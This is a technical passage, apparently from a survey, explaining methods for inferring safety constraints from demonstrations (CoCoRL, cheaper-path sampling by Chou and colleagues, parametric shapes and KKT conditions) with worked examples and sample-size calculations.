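Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, correctly point out that Proposition 2 doesn't apply to their method, because it scales the learned constraint separately for each task. In the example, the method could multiply a single cost by 1 for the first demonstrator and by 2 for the second. But the scaled penalty alone still leaves an agent indifferent between fast and slow. Their solver avoids this indifference by raising the weight of the cost when a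 policy exceeds the limit, lowering it otherwise, and returning an even mixture of the policies it found.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) are more favourable to inverse reinforcement learning. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they prove that constraint inference with a known reward reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for some classes of cost function. The main condition is that multiplying any cost in the class by any non-negative number gives another cost in the class. The learned cost can then include the scaling factor that a constrained solver would otherwise have to find. Their simpler method matched or outperformed earlier ones on a set of continuous-control benchmarks.

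This doesn't contradict the two propositions. The reduction covers one expert with one known reward, and Lindner and colleagues agree that a suitable penalty always exists in that case. The problem arises when the task changes and the penalty needs a different scale. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing sample sizes. Folding the constraint into the reward takes fewer samples, but the corrected reward may not keep the policy safe in a new environment.

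### What the learner gives up

Inefficient demonstrators can make the hull less useful, though not less safe. Lindner and colleagues measure this loss as policy regret, the highest return that any truly safe policy could earn on a new task minus the highest return available within the hull.

If the new reward is also a weighted sum of the features, one of the hull's corners has the highest return in the hull, and every corner is a demonstration. CoCoRL's return on the new task therefore equals that of whichever demonstrated policy does best on it. This supports Kim and colleagues' objection that the learner merely replays earlier behaviour and might be "extremely suboptimal on any new task".

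The objection is weaker in two situations. In the first, the reward depends on something the features leave out. The features only need to capture the costs for the hull to be safe, and many policies with the same feature expectations may earn different returns. In the second, the environment has changed, so the demonstrators' own policies would produce different averages, and the learner has to find new behaviour that brings the averages back into the hull.

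Kim and colleagues accept stronger assumptions in return for better performance. Their learner knows each task's reward and a family of costs that contains the true one. It alternates between two steps:

1. Choose the cost in the family that most separates the learner's policies so far from the expert's.
2. Find the policy with the highest reward that incurs no more of this cost than the expert does.

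They prove that one of the resulting policies earns at least as much reward as the expert, and that the amount by which its true cost can exceed the expert's shrinks to zero over many rounds. The expert need not be optimal, but the guarantee covers only the task that the expert demonstrated.

For new tasks, Kim and colleagues give a condition, which they call strong, under which the demonstrations identify the true cost up to scale. There must be as many distinct optimal experts as state-action pairs, each expert must be exactly at the limit, and none can be a mixture of the others. A grid of 100 cells with four actions would need 400 such experts.

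The method of Papadopoulos and Vouros also needs observed rewards. It scores each action by a mixture of expected reward and estimated safety, and it allows some potentially unsafe steps to make high-reward runs much more likely. CoCoRL does not trade safety for reward, so it stays within the hull no matter how high the reward is outside it.

### How many demonstrators are enough

Theorem 3 of Lindner and colleagues gives conditions under which the regret disappears. It assumes that every demonstrator is exactly optimal and that the rewards of the demonstrators and of the new task come from the same distribution. The true safe set is a polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners, and an optimal demonstrator sits at one of them, ties aside. A new task can cause regret only if no demonstrator has reached the corner that is best for it. If the safe set has at most v corners, the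 probability of regret is at most δ once the number of demonstrators k satisfies:

k ≥ log(δ/v) / log(1 − δ/v)

With 100 corners and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 15,200 demonstrations.

The formula comes from bounding the probability that each corner causes regret. A corner that is best for a fraction p of tasks causes regret when it is best for the new task but for none of the k demonstrators' tasks, which has probability p(1 − p)ᵏ. If p is at most δ/v, so is this product. If p is larger, then (1 − p)ᵏ is smaller than (1 − δ/v)ᵏ, and the formula makes k large enough that (1 − δ/v)ᵏ is at most δ/v. Summed over the v corners, the probability of regret is at most δ.

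This reasoning overestimates how many demonstrations are needed. For any p, the product p(1 − p)ᵏ is at most 1/(ek), where e is about 2.718, so the total is at most v/(ek). About 740 demonstrations are therefore enough for the same assurance. If all 100 corners are equally likely, about 300 are enough.

CoCoRL can guarantee this because the number of corners is finite, whereas no safe learner can guarantee it for half-planes under every distribution of tasks. The method's weakness is that the number of corners can grow steeply with the number of features. The table below uses McMullen's upper bound theorem to give the largest number of corners a polytope with 20 faces can have. Some of these faces come from the cost limits and the rest from what is physically possible in the environment.

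| Features | Most corners with 20 faces | Demonstrations by Theorem 3 (δ = 0.05) | Demonstrations by the tighter calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2,400 | 150 |
| 3 | 36 | 4,700 | 270 |
| 5 | 272 | 47,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 4,004 | 900,000 | 29,500 |

These are worst cases, and many corners may never be optimal for any realistic task. But the general solution, which uses one feature for every state-action pair, can involve a very large number of corners. A grid of 100 cells with four actions has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰, and each may be a corner. In additional experiments, Lindner and colleagues found that more feature dimensions required more demonstrations.

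Exact optimality is unrealistic for human demonstrators, so Theorem 4 assumes Boltzmann rationality instead. Each demonstrator picks a safe policy with probability proportional to exp(β × return). Demonstrators nearly always pick a policy close to the best safe one when β is large, and choose uniformly at random among the safe policies when β = 0. The expected regret still tends to zero as demonstrations accumulate, because every safe policy has some chance of being picked.

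However, convergence may be very slow. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, returns lie between 0 and 10, so even at β = 1 one safe policy can be e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as another. A demonstrator with a low β also has little reason to go near a corner, so the hull covers mostly the middle of the safe set.

### Estimated averages

All these theorems assume that the learner knows the demonstrators' feature expectations exactly. In practice, it estimates them by averaging a finite number of recorded runs from each demonstrator, so every corner of the hull is slightly misplaced. If a corner is misplaced outwards, the hull may include unsafe policies.

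Theorem 5 bounds this error. If each demonstrator supplies more than

d · log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

runs, where n is the number of constraints, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policies in the estimated hull exceed no limit by more than ε. With 10 features, 5 constraints, 100 demonstrators, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this requires about 46,000 runs per demonstrator, or 4.6 million in all.

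If costs lie between 0 and 1, the discounted cost of one run in this case lies between 0 and 10. Hoeffding's inequality then implies that the average over N runs falls short of the true cost by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2Nε²(1 − γ)²). There are 500 such averages, one for each demonstrator and constraint, and their failure probabilities must add up to no more than 0.05. This direct calculation again gives an N of about 46,000. Halving ε would quadruple N.

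Even with so many runs, the result is only what Lindner and colleagues call ε-safety. If the limit is 6, a policy from the hull may reach 6.1. The learner can't fix this by lowering the limit to 5.9, because the limit is unknown.

In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues describe a smaller set, the guaranteed hull, which contains only the points that lie in the convex hull for all true feature expectations within the margins of error. With one feature and two demonstrators measured at 2.0 and 6.0, each with a margin of 0.1, the guaranteed hull runs from 2.1 to 5.9. Policies in it are safe without any allowance of ε, as long as the margins of error are correct. The guaranteed hull can be empty if the demonstrations are close together or the margins are wide.

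Cutting the runs short adds a smaller error, since feature expectations are sums over infinitely many steps. Abbeel and Ng show how long the runs must be to keep this error small. With γ = 0.9, stopping after 44 steps changes each sum by less than 0.1.

### Experiments on grids and at an intersection

The gridworld experiments used 10-by-10 grids and 100 random seeds. Agents earned rewards for reaching goal cells, and the constraints limited how often they could visit certain other cells. Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning. The first inferred a separate reward from each demonstration and averaged the rewards. The second split each inferred reward into an individual part and a penalty shared by all the demonstrations. The third received the demonstrators' true rewards and learned only the shared penalty.

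CoCoRL returned safe policies, whereas the alternatives often returned unsafe ones and generally performed worse. The failure of the last method is the most revealing, because that method was given information that CoCoRL wasn't. Proposition 2 explains why this information wasn't enough.

The driving experiments used a simulated intersection, about 200 demonstrations and five random seeds. The learned constraints again led to safe driving, including on tasks that the demonstrations hadn't covered and among other drivers who behaved differently. Five seeds is a small sample, and 200 demonstrations are far fewer than Theorem 3 requires for a safe set with more than a few corners. The good returns are therefore an empirical finding about one simulator, and the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

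The claim that safety transfers to new drivers has a firmer basis. Every point of the hull satisfies φⱼ · x ≤ ξⱼ regardless of the environment, so a policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull is safe in a new environment too, provided that the costs and limits haven't changed. But such a policy may not exist there. For example, if the other drivers are more aggressive, it may be impossible to keep the average distance to other cars that the demonstrators kept.

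When the search found no policy within the inferred constraints, the car stood still by default. This is sensible at a simulated intersection, but it could be the worst choice in heavy traffic or on a railway crossing. The default comes from the experimenters' knowledge of driving. The inferred constraints show that standing still is safe only if its feature expectations lie inside the hull.

### Features that miss the danger

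The guarantee holds only if the features capture everything the costs depend on. Suppose the only feature is a car's speed, and two safe demonstrators drive at a constant 30 and a constant 50 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. The hull then contains every policy with an average speed between 30 and 50. A car that spends half its time at 20 and half at 70 averages 45, so CoCoRL would classify it as safe, although it exceeds the limit half the time. The guarantee fails here because the cost of exceeding 50 isn't proportional to speed.

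A separate feature for each range of speeds would solve the problem, but it would also add dimensions, which require more demonstrations. The designer must therefore guess in advance what might matter. If the guess is wrong, the designer may not be able to tell from the demonstrations, since all of them are safe.

Replaying demonstrated policies exactly is more robust. If an agent flips a coin at the start and then follows one demonstrator's policy exactly, in that demonstrator's own environment, the mixture is safe whatever the features are, because its expected cost is the average of the two policies' expected costs. Wrong features are a risk only for new behaviour whose feature averages match those of such a mixture. The limitation that Kim and colleagues criticise is therefore also the most robust part of the guarantee.

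Even replay fails if a demonstrator's policy was unsafe, because one such policy can pull the hull beyond the true safe set.

### Safe on average

A policy can be safe in CoCoRL's sense and still have disastrous runs. In the driving experiments, the limits allowed collisions in up to 5% of steps and speeding in up to 20%. If all runs were equally long, a car that drove perfectly in 19 out of 20 runs and was in collision at every step of the other would meet the collision limit.

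A limit on the average cost only loosely limits the cost of individual runs. For example, if a run's total cost can range from 0 to 10 and its expected value is at most 6, Markov's inequality guarantees only that no more than two thirds of runs have a total cost of 9 or more.

The exception is a hard constraint, because an average cost of zero means that every run has zero cost, apart from runs with probability zero. If all the demonstrators' policies satisfy a hard constraint, so does every policy in the hull. But this holds only if the feature expectations are exact. A demonstrator who causes an accident once in 10,000 runs will probably cause none in the first 1,000, so the estimated cost will be zero even though the true cost is positive.

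## Forbidden regions inferred from cheaper paths not taken

N-SAM\* and CoCoRL build their safe sets from what demonstrators did. The method that Chou and colleagues published in 2018 also uses what demonstrators could have done but didn't. It requires the demonstrator's cost function, such as distance or travel time, and a model of how the robot moves. If the demonstration is optimal, every lower-cost path that the robot could physically follow from the same start to the same goal must violate the hidden constraint at some point.

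The output is a region that is guaranteed to be unsafe. A planner can use it to rule places out, but places outside the region may still be forbidden.

Suppose a robot can move at most 2.5 metres per step, and the constraint applies only to the places where it stops. Its goal is 4 metres to the east, so it needs two steps. The demonstrator stops 1.5 metres north of the midpoint and travels 5 metres in all. With one exception, every other stopping place within reach of both the start and the goal would have made the trip shorter, so those places must be forbidden. They fill a lens-shaped area 3 metres long and 1 metre wide. The exception is the point 1.5 metres south of the midpoint. Stopping there would also make the trip exactly 5 metres, so the demonstration doesn't show whether that point is forbidden.

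A three-step trip would be less informative because it has two stopping places. If such a trip were cheaper but not taken, we could infer only that at least one of the two places is forbidden. Much of the algorithm deals with this ambiguity.

### Sampling the cheaper paths

A path with dozens of steps has far too many cheaper alternatives to list. Chou and colleagues draw a random selection of them using hit-and-run sampling, which treats a whole path, with all its states and control inputs, as a single point in a high-dimensional space.

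1. Begin at the point that represents the demonstration.
2. Pick a random direction and find the stretch of that line on which paths are cheaper than the demonstration.
3. Jump to a random position on the stretch and record the new path as unsafe.
4. Repeat from the new position.

In the long run the samples spread evenly over the cheaper paths. Step 2 is easy when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, because the cheaper paths then form an ellipsoid and a quadratic equation gives the ends of the stretch of line inside it. For a car with a limited turning rate, the line may enter and leave the set of cheaper paths several times, so the sampler tries positions along the line and narrows its search after each failure. It also discards paths that exceed the robot's control limits.

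The sampler misses many cheaper paths. This weakens the evidence but can't make it incorrect, because each recorded path violates the safety constraints regardless of the other paths.

A cheaper path that the demonstrator did not take is weaker evidence when it crosses more cells of unknown status. A grid of 25 cells has 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible unsafe sets. A cheaper path through one unknown cell excludes the half of these sets in which that cell is safe. A cheaper path through five unknown cells excludes only the one in 32 in which all five are safe.

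Chou and colleagues hold most of the demonstration fixed and resample only a short piece. If a lower-cost path differs from the demonstration at only one point, that point must be forbidden. If the total cost is a sum over steps, the sampler can work on the piece alone, because lowering its cost lowers the cost of the whole path.

### Proving that a cell is forbidden

The next stage divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is safe. An integer program, meaning an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, looks for values that meet two conditions:

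- Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells on each demonstration;
- Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells on each cheaper path.

Any solution is a consistent hypothesis, but it may be wrong. To get a guarantee, the learner fixes each unvisited cell's value at 0 (safe), one cell at a time, and runs the program again. If no solution exists, every consistent hypothesis forbids the cell, so the learner adds it to the guaranteed unsafe region. For example, suppose a cheaper path crosses only cells A and B, and another demonstration passes through A, so A is safe. If B were also safe, the path would contain no forbidden cell, so B is guaranteed unsafe. The test needs one program per cell, and the programs can run in parallel.

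On the grid, the hypothesis that every unvisited cell is forbidden meets both conditions, so no unvisited cell can be proven safe. The guaranteed safe region is therefore just the cells that the demonstrators visited.

The cells can be ranges of terrain steepness instead of places, as in one experiment with a wheeled robot that slips on slopes of 0.05 or more. A single demonstration on hilly ground was enough to recover this limit exactly. Steepness is a good feature because a violation on one hillside is evidence about every other hillside of the same slope.

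### The five-by-five grid

The small grid mentioned earlier shows how much the shorter paths not taken contribute. Agents move between neighbouring cells, including diagonally, and take the shortest route that avoids a U-shaped forbidden area. The grid is small enough for Chou and colleagues to list every shorter path instead of sampling them. The counts below are theirs, except for the number of visited cells, which can be derived from their counts because each unvisited cell doubles the number of possibilities.

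| Demonstrations | Cells visited so far | Possible unsafe sets, from safe paths alone | Possible unsafe sets, with cheaper paths added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 13 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 15 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 17 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited. Six of them are guaranteed unsafe. The three remaining possible sets of forbidden cells differ only in whether they include the seventh cell, the eighth or both.

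More demonstrations would not help, as a U-shaped forbidden region shows. A three-by-three block of cells in the middle of the grid, without the middle cell of its top row, forms a U of eight forbidden cells. For each of the three cells on either side of the U, some shortcut crosses that cell and no other forbidden one. An agent that goes the long way round instead reveals that the cell is forbidden.

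The two doubtful cells are the centre of the block and the one below it. The only permitted cell next to the centre is the notch, so a path that enters the centre must either turn back, which doesn't shorten it, or go on through another forbidden cell. The only permitted cell next to the one below the centre is in the row under the U, and walking along that row is always shorter than stepping up and down again. Going straight down from the notch through both cells is a shortcut, and an agent that doesn't take it shows that at least one of the two is forbidden. But no task has a shortcut that uses only one of them. Since both are forbidden, no demonstration that obeys the constraints will pass through either.

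With a different cost function, such as one that gives a cleaning robot a large reward for each cell it covers, the robot's failure to step from the notch into the centre would prove that the centre is forbidden. Chou and colleagues note that some cost functions reveal much more about a constraint than others, and that path length, the usual choice in motion planning, is not very informative.

The guaranteed unsafe region also omits the fact that at least one of the two doubtful cells is forbidden, because it contains only the six proven cells. A planner that avoids only those six could send a robot straight down from the notch through both doubtful cells, a path that the demonstrations have already shown to be forbidden. To prevent this, the planner would also have to keep the original condition that at least one of the two is forbidden.

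### Only the outer shell can be learned

Chou and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if a robot on a grid moves at most Δx per step, the learner can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the edge of the forbidden set, no matter how many demonstrations the learner has.

To conclude that a particular state on a cheaper path is forbidden, the learner must know that every other state on the path is safe. The robot moves at most Δx between consecutive states, so the forbidden state is at most Δx from the safe states just before and after it.

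If a robot moves 1 metre per step around a square building 10 metres wide, the learner can prove at most that the outermost metre of the building is forbidden, which is 36 of its 100 square metres. With 10-centimetre steps, this area falls to about 4 square metres. With continuous motion, it shrinks to the boundary, which has no area.

A complete shell would be enough for a robot that starts outside, because it can't reach the interior without stopping in the shell. But the shell is seldom complete. Along a long straight wall, no shortcut passes through just one forbidden point, so the wall isn't proven unsafe, although its corners are easy to prove. Partly for this reason, the guaranteed unsafe region in the experiments was usually much smaller than the true one. A planner that treated everything outside the guaranteed region as free might plan a path through the middle of a wall.

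If the robot's dynamics allow only one path from the start to the goal in the given number of steps, the demonstrator had no alternative, so the demonstration does not show that any region is forbidden.

### What discretisation does to the guarantee

Real robots move continuously, but the program receives only sampled points along the path. Sampling lets the learner prove interior states unsafe, since it turns continuous motion into steps, but it also creates a new kind of error. A cheaper path may cut across the corner of an obstacle between two sampled points, so that all its sampled points are safe. The program still infers that one of them is forbidden. If demonstrations have visited all the others, it wrongly marks the remaining point as unsafe.

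The error is limited because the true violation lies somewhere on the same piece of path. Theorem 2 therefore guarantees only that the learned region lies inside the true unsafe set enlarged on all sides by a fixed margin. In the 2018 version, the margin was the top speed multiplied by the duration of the longest resampled piece. The journal version, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019), tightens it to the greatest distance between any two points on a piece, plus the radius of a grid cell.

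Even the tightened margin is loose. In an experiment with a simulated car, it was 8.2 units on a map about 8 units wide, so the theorem ruled out almost nothing. The learner marked some safe cells as guaranteed unsafe because the cheaper paths detoured through those cells and made up the extra distance by cutting through the obstacle.

Finer sampling can reduce the margin. If every cell that a path crosses contains at least one sampled point, the margin drops to the radius of a cell, or about 0.35 units for cells half a unit wide. It drops to zero if no cell straddles the edge of the obstacle, but the cells can't be deliberately aligned with the edge because its location is unknown. When a later demonstration passes through a cell that was declared unsafe, Chou and colleagues also discard the cheaper path that led to the mistake, though this helps only in areas that demonstrations reach.

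On a grid, falsely proving that a cell is forbidden makes a planner less efficient but not less safe. The guaranteed safe region comes only from visited cells, so the error can't make another cell look safe.

### Demonstrators who are inefficient or disobedient

The allowance for inefficiency works as in the speed-limit example. If a demonstration has a cost of 11 and may be up to 10 per cent above the optimum, only paths with a cost below 11/1.1 = 10 are certain to be unsafe. With an allowance of 50 per cent, the threshold falls to about 7.3. If even a straight line to the goal has a higher cost than that, no path can be inferred to be unsafe from the demonstration.

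The allowance is measured against the best path overall, which is a demanding standard. A driver who takes the best route around the left of a lake may still be far from optimal if the route around the right is much shorter. Later methods replace sampling with conditions that hold at any locally optimal path, and Zhang and colleagues generate synthetic violations from learned dynamics.

The learner must also have the right cost function, since a demonstrator with another aim may avoid places that are permitted. *DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that turns spoken-style commands into the motions of a robot arm. The system first infers the cost function from demonstrations in which the forbidden region does not affect the best path, then infers the constraint from others in which the arm has to avoid the region. If the learned cost is wrong, the inferred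 violations may be wrong too.

A single rule violation by the demonstrator can make the learner misclassify both a forbidden cell and a permitted one. Suppose the demonstrator takes an illegal shortcut through cell A that is cheaper than the best lawful path. Any path cheaper than the shortcut must also break a rule, so the learner is right to call it unsafe. But the learner now believes that A is safe. If one of those cheaper paths crosses only A and a permitted cell B, the learner wrongly concludes that B is forbidden.

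### The human driving experiment

Chou and colleagues tested their approach on people who steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. They had no measured bound on how inefficient the drivers were, so they assumed one. For a demonstration of cost c, they treated every path cheaper than 0.9c as certainly unsafe. This amounts to assuming that drivers were at most 11 per cent above the optimum. Between 0.9c and c, they let their belief that a path was unsafe fall in a straight line from 1 to 0:

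p = 1 − (c′ − 0.9c) / (0.1c)

Here c′ is the cost of the cheaper path. If the driver's path has a cost of 11, a path with a cost of 9.9 is certainly unsafe, one with a cost of 10.45 is unsafe with probability ½, and one with a cost just under 11 is probably safe.

A program with yes/no cells can't use such beliefs, so the experiment replaced O(z) with a probability between 0 and 1. The probabilities along each cheaper path must add up to at least p. Many maps satisfy this, and the program picks the smoothest, where neighbouring cells have similar values.

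This version uses more of the data but no longer proves that any cell is forbidden. Its output is a single map that depends on the preference for smoothness. The condition on the sum is also weak. If a path through five cells is certainly unsafe, the program may give each cell a 0.2 probability of being forbidden, so that none of them looks dangerous. If these probabilities were independent, the path would have about a one-in-three chance of being safe.

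The map had the largest error of all the grid experiments, which Chou and colleagues attribute to mislabelled paths. Even the paths labelled as certain could be mislabelled, because those labels depend on the assumed 0.9. If the best lawful path had cost 8.5 and the driver's had cost 11, a lawful path costing 9 would count as a proven violation.

### Carrying the inference beyond the boundary

Grids become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. With ten cells per dimension, a six-dimensional space has a million cells, and proving that one cell is forbidden doesn't show whether its neighbors are. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the cells with an assumed shape. A box in six dimensions has only twelve unknown numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each dimension. The learner looks for values that put every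 demonstrated point outside the forbidden shape and at least one point of every cheaper path inside it.

Knowing the shape of the forbidden set lets the learner infer more from the same demonstrations. Suppose demonstrations on a line have passed through positions 2 and 8, and the learner has deduced from cheaper paths not taken that 4 and 6 are forbidden. If the forbidden set could be any set of positions, the learner knows nothing about the rest of the line. If it is a single interval, everything from 4 to 6 must be forbidden, and everything below 2 or above 8 must be safe, including positions that no path has tested. The interval's endpoints must lie between 2 and 4 and between 6 and 8.

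| Position | Any set possible | One interval | Up to two intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | undecided | guaranteed safe | undecided |
| 2 | guaranteed safe | guaranteed safe | guaranteed safe |
| 3 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 4 | guaranteed unsafe | guaranteed unsafe | guaranteed unsafe |
| 5 | undecided | guaranteed unsafe | undecided |

The shell theorem no longer limits the result. The learner can now prove that a region is unsafe whenever the shell and the shape together imply it, even deep inside an obstacle. To determine how far the proof extends around a given point, a solver finds the smallest cube around it that contains a position that some consistent hypothesis permits. Every smaller cube is guaranteed unsafe. A similar search finds cubes that are guaranteed safe, which the grid method could not do.

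### How many boxes to assume

The last column of the table shows that allowing a second interval removes every conclusion that assuming a single interval had added. The second interval isn't needed to explain the data, so it could be at any unvisited position.

Complex obstacles raise the same problem. Chou and colleagues approximate them with several boxes, adding a box whenever the current boxes can't explain the demonstrations. They prove that both guaranteed regions are correct if the learner assumes at least as many boxes as the true obstacle needs, but that either may be wrong if it assumes fewer. The demonstrations can't establish an upper limit on the number of boxes needed, because there may always be another obstacle that no demonstrator had reason to avoid. A learner that assumes one box in a room with two obstacles may certify the second obstacle's location as safe.

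Allowing a generous number of boxes restores the guarantee but makes it much less useful. If boxes can be arbitrarily small, one spare box is enough to reduce the guaranteed safe region to the demonstrated points. Guaranteeing safety beyond those points therefore requires outside knowledge that no further obstacle exists, or that obstacles have some minimum size.

In one experiment by Chou and colleagues, the obstacle was a U that takes exactly three boxes to describe. After two demonstrations, two boxes could still explain the data, and the learner wrongly included some safe states in its guaranteed unsafe region. The third demonstration required a third box, and the errors vanished. A diagonal obstacle shaped like the letter I was harder because no finite number of axis-aligned boxes fits it exactly. The learner used three boxes after one demonstration and six after four, and it covered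 far more of both the safe and the unsafe set than the grid method did.

### When a false violation makes a place look safe

A shape also lets errors spread in a way that the grid does not. In a corollary in the journal version, Chou and colleagues assert that the guaranteed safe region remains correct even when the program is given only sampled points of continuous paths, but this doesn't hold for every shape.

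Suppose a machine vibrates at speeds between 4 and 5 and must not run there, and the learner knows that the forbidden speeds form one interval. Other demonstrations have shown that 3 and 5.5 are safe. A cheaper run goes from speed 3 up to 6 and back, but it is sampled only at 3 and 6. The learner concludes that 6 is forbidden and that the whole interval therefore lies above 5.5, so it wrongly certifies 4.5 as safe. The proof fails because it assumes that each cheaper path has at least one sampled point in the true forbidden set. Overestimating the demonstrator's efficiency can cause the same failure, since it can also lead the learner to infer a violation from a path with no forbidden sampled points.

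The corollary does hold when the permitted set is a box. The smallest box around the demonstrated points excludes more than any other candidate, so it is always the best explanation of the cheaper paths, even if some of their labels are wrong. This box is therefore the guaranteed safe region, and a safe learner of action preconditions would return the same one. The cheaper paths can't change this region and serve only to prove which states outside it are forbidden.

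### Results with assumed shapes

Chou and colleagues ran the experiments below on an ordinary laptop. The robot arm had to keep the position and tilt of its hand within limits, as if it were carrying a full cup to a person. The drone had to keep its rotation speeds within limits.

| Unknown constraint | Assumed shape | Demonstrations | Time to sample paths | Time to find the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
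| U-shaped obstacle | none (grid) | 11 | 11.5 min | 3 min |
| U-shaped obstacle | three boxes | 6 | 1.5 min | 27 s |
| Pose of the arm's hand | box in six dimensions | 7 | 12.5 min | 1.2 s |
| Pose of the arm's hand, human demonstrator | box in six dimensions | 5 | 9 min | 1.2 s |
| Rotation speeds of the drone | box in three dimensions | 2 | 8.5 min | 12 s |

The learner recovered the U exactly with the three-box shape. It also recovered both guaranteed regions exactly for the drone, and came very close for the arm with computed demonstrations. These results required demonstrations that reached the limits, because the guaranteed safe region is the smallest box around the demonstrated points and can match the true box only if the demonstrations reach every face. Chou and colleagues chose informative demonstrations, and when they repeated the U experiment with random ones, the learner needed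 more of them.

The journal version also compares a learned constraint with a learned penalty. The constraint method recovered a square obstacle exactly from two demonstrations that went around it. The penalty method was given the obstacle's location and had to learn only the size of the penalty for entering it. A penalty of 0.15 per forbidden point reproduced both demonstrations, but from new starting points, the optimal path under that penalty sometimes went through the obstacle.

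In the experiment with a human demonstrator, the person used handheld controllers to drag a virtual arm from start to goal. Chou and colleagues again treated a path as unsafe only if its cost was below 0.9 times the cost of the human's path. When the program couldn't rule out all of these paths, it was allowed to ignore as few as necessary. After four demonstrations, the learner still greatly overestimated the forbidden range of one angle. The fifth demonstration included extreme values of that angle, and most of the error disappeared.

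## Safe and unsafe regions inferred from locally optimal motions

People who steer a robot arm often settle on a locally optimal path, one that no small adjustment would improve. A better path may also satisfy the safety constraints, just as a driver who takes the best route around one side of a lake may have missed a shorter one around the other.

In 2020, Chou and colleagues published a method that requires demonstrations to be only locally optimal and works even when the learner knows the demonstrator's cost function only roughly. The learner solves a set of equations that every locally optimal path must satisfy, rather than sampling lower-cost paths. This gives a guaranteed safe region and a guaranteed unsafe region.

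### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

The equations are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard tool of optimisation. A ball rolling down a slope comes to rest on level ground or against a wall that balances gravity's pull down the slope. For a demonstration, the cost function is like the slope and the constraints are like the walls. If a small change to the path would still lower the cost, some constraint must rule out that change. If no known constraint does, the unknown one must.

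Let ξ be the recorded path and c(ξ) its cost. The known equations h(ξ) = 0 describe how the robot moves and where it starts and finishes, and g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 is the unknown constraint with parameter θ. For a locally optimal path, there are numbers λ and ν, the multipliers, such that:

- g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0, so the path obeys the constraint;
- λ ≥ 0, so a wall can push but not pull;
- λ · g(ξ, θ) = 0, so a wall pushes only where the path touches it (complementary slackness);
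- ∇c(ξ) + λ∇g(ξ, θ) + ν∇h(ξ) = 0, so the pushes exactly cancel the slope (stationarity).

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the slope. Every constraint has its own λ at every time step. Known inequalities, such as limits on motor power, have the same kind of multiplier.

The learner starts from the path and uses these conditions to solve for θ and the multipliers, whereas an engineer normally knows the constraints and uses the conditions to find the best path.

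### A dial with a forbidden band

In a one-dimensional example, a technician wants to set a dial x as close as possible to 6, so the cost is (x − 6)². The dial has a forbidden band from θ to θ + 2, and the learner knows the band's width but not its position. The technician turns the dial up from 0 in small steps and stops at 3.

The slope of the cost at 3 is 2(3 − 6) = −6, so turning the dial further would still lower the cost. If the band lies above the dial, the constraint is x − θ ≤ 0, with gradient 1. Stationarity then requires −6 + λ = 0, so λ = 6. Because the multiplier is positive, the dial must be touching the edge of the band, so θ = 3.

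The band cannot lie just below the dial, from 1 to 3. The constraint would then be θ + 2 − x ≤ 0, with gradient −1, and stationarity would require λ = −6, which the second condition rules out. The only consistent hypothesis is θ = 3, so everything strictly between 3 and 5 is guaranteed unsafe and the rest of the dial is guaranteed safe.

The technician's choice is not globally optimal, since a setting of 6 is also allowed and has zero cost. A learner who assumed global optimality would infer that every setting between 3 and 9 is forbidden, because each has a lower cost than 3. No band of width 2 covers that range, so the learner would notice the contradiction in this case. Chou and colleagues show in a planar example that assuming global optimality can also make the estimate of a forbidden region non-conservative.

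### From the conditions to a solver

Complementary slackness is an either-or condition, because either the multiplier is zero or the path touches the wall. Staying outside a box involves a similar choice, since the robot must be beyond at least one face but it doesn't matter which. Chou and colleagues encode these choices in a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. For a multiplier λ and a distance d from the edge, they write:

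λ ≤ M·z₁, d ≤ M·z₂, z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1

Here M is a large constant. At most one of z₁ and z₂ can be 1, so at least one of λ and d must be 0. M must exceed any value that λ or d could take. With M = 5, the dial example would have no solution, because the true explanation has a multiplier of 6.

The program stays linear only if θ shifts the faces of the forbidden shape without tilting them, as it does for boxes and unions of boxes. For an ellipse of unknown proportions, θ also changes the direction in which the boundary pushes on the path, so the stationarity condition contains a product of two unknown continuous quantities. Chou and colleagues replace this product with a free variable wherever the path touches the boundary, which in effect lets the boundary push in any direction there. This admits extra hypotheses, so the guaranteed regions can shrink but remain correct. The program can no longer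 return θ, but it can still classify points as safe or unsafe.

### Safe, unsafe or unsure

Checking a point now takes two runs of this program, one to find a hypothesis that forbids the point and one to find a hypothesis that permits it. If both runs have solutions, the answer is "unsure".

Suppose the only record shows a technician turning the dial down from 9 and stopping at 6. The slope there is zero, so no constraint is needed to explain the stop, and the forbidden band could be anywhere that doesn't include 6. A query about 5 would return "unsure", because 5 is unsafe if the band runs from 4 to 6 but safe if it runs from 0 to 2. If neither run has a solution for some point, no hypothesis fits the demonstrations, and at least one assumption must be wrong.

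A planner can run the query for each point it considers, or it can use a precomputed map of guaranteed safe boxes. The learner builds this map by extracting guaranteed safe cubes around one point after another, as in the earlier work with assumed shapes.

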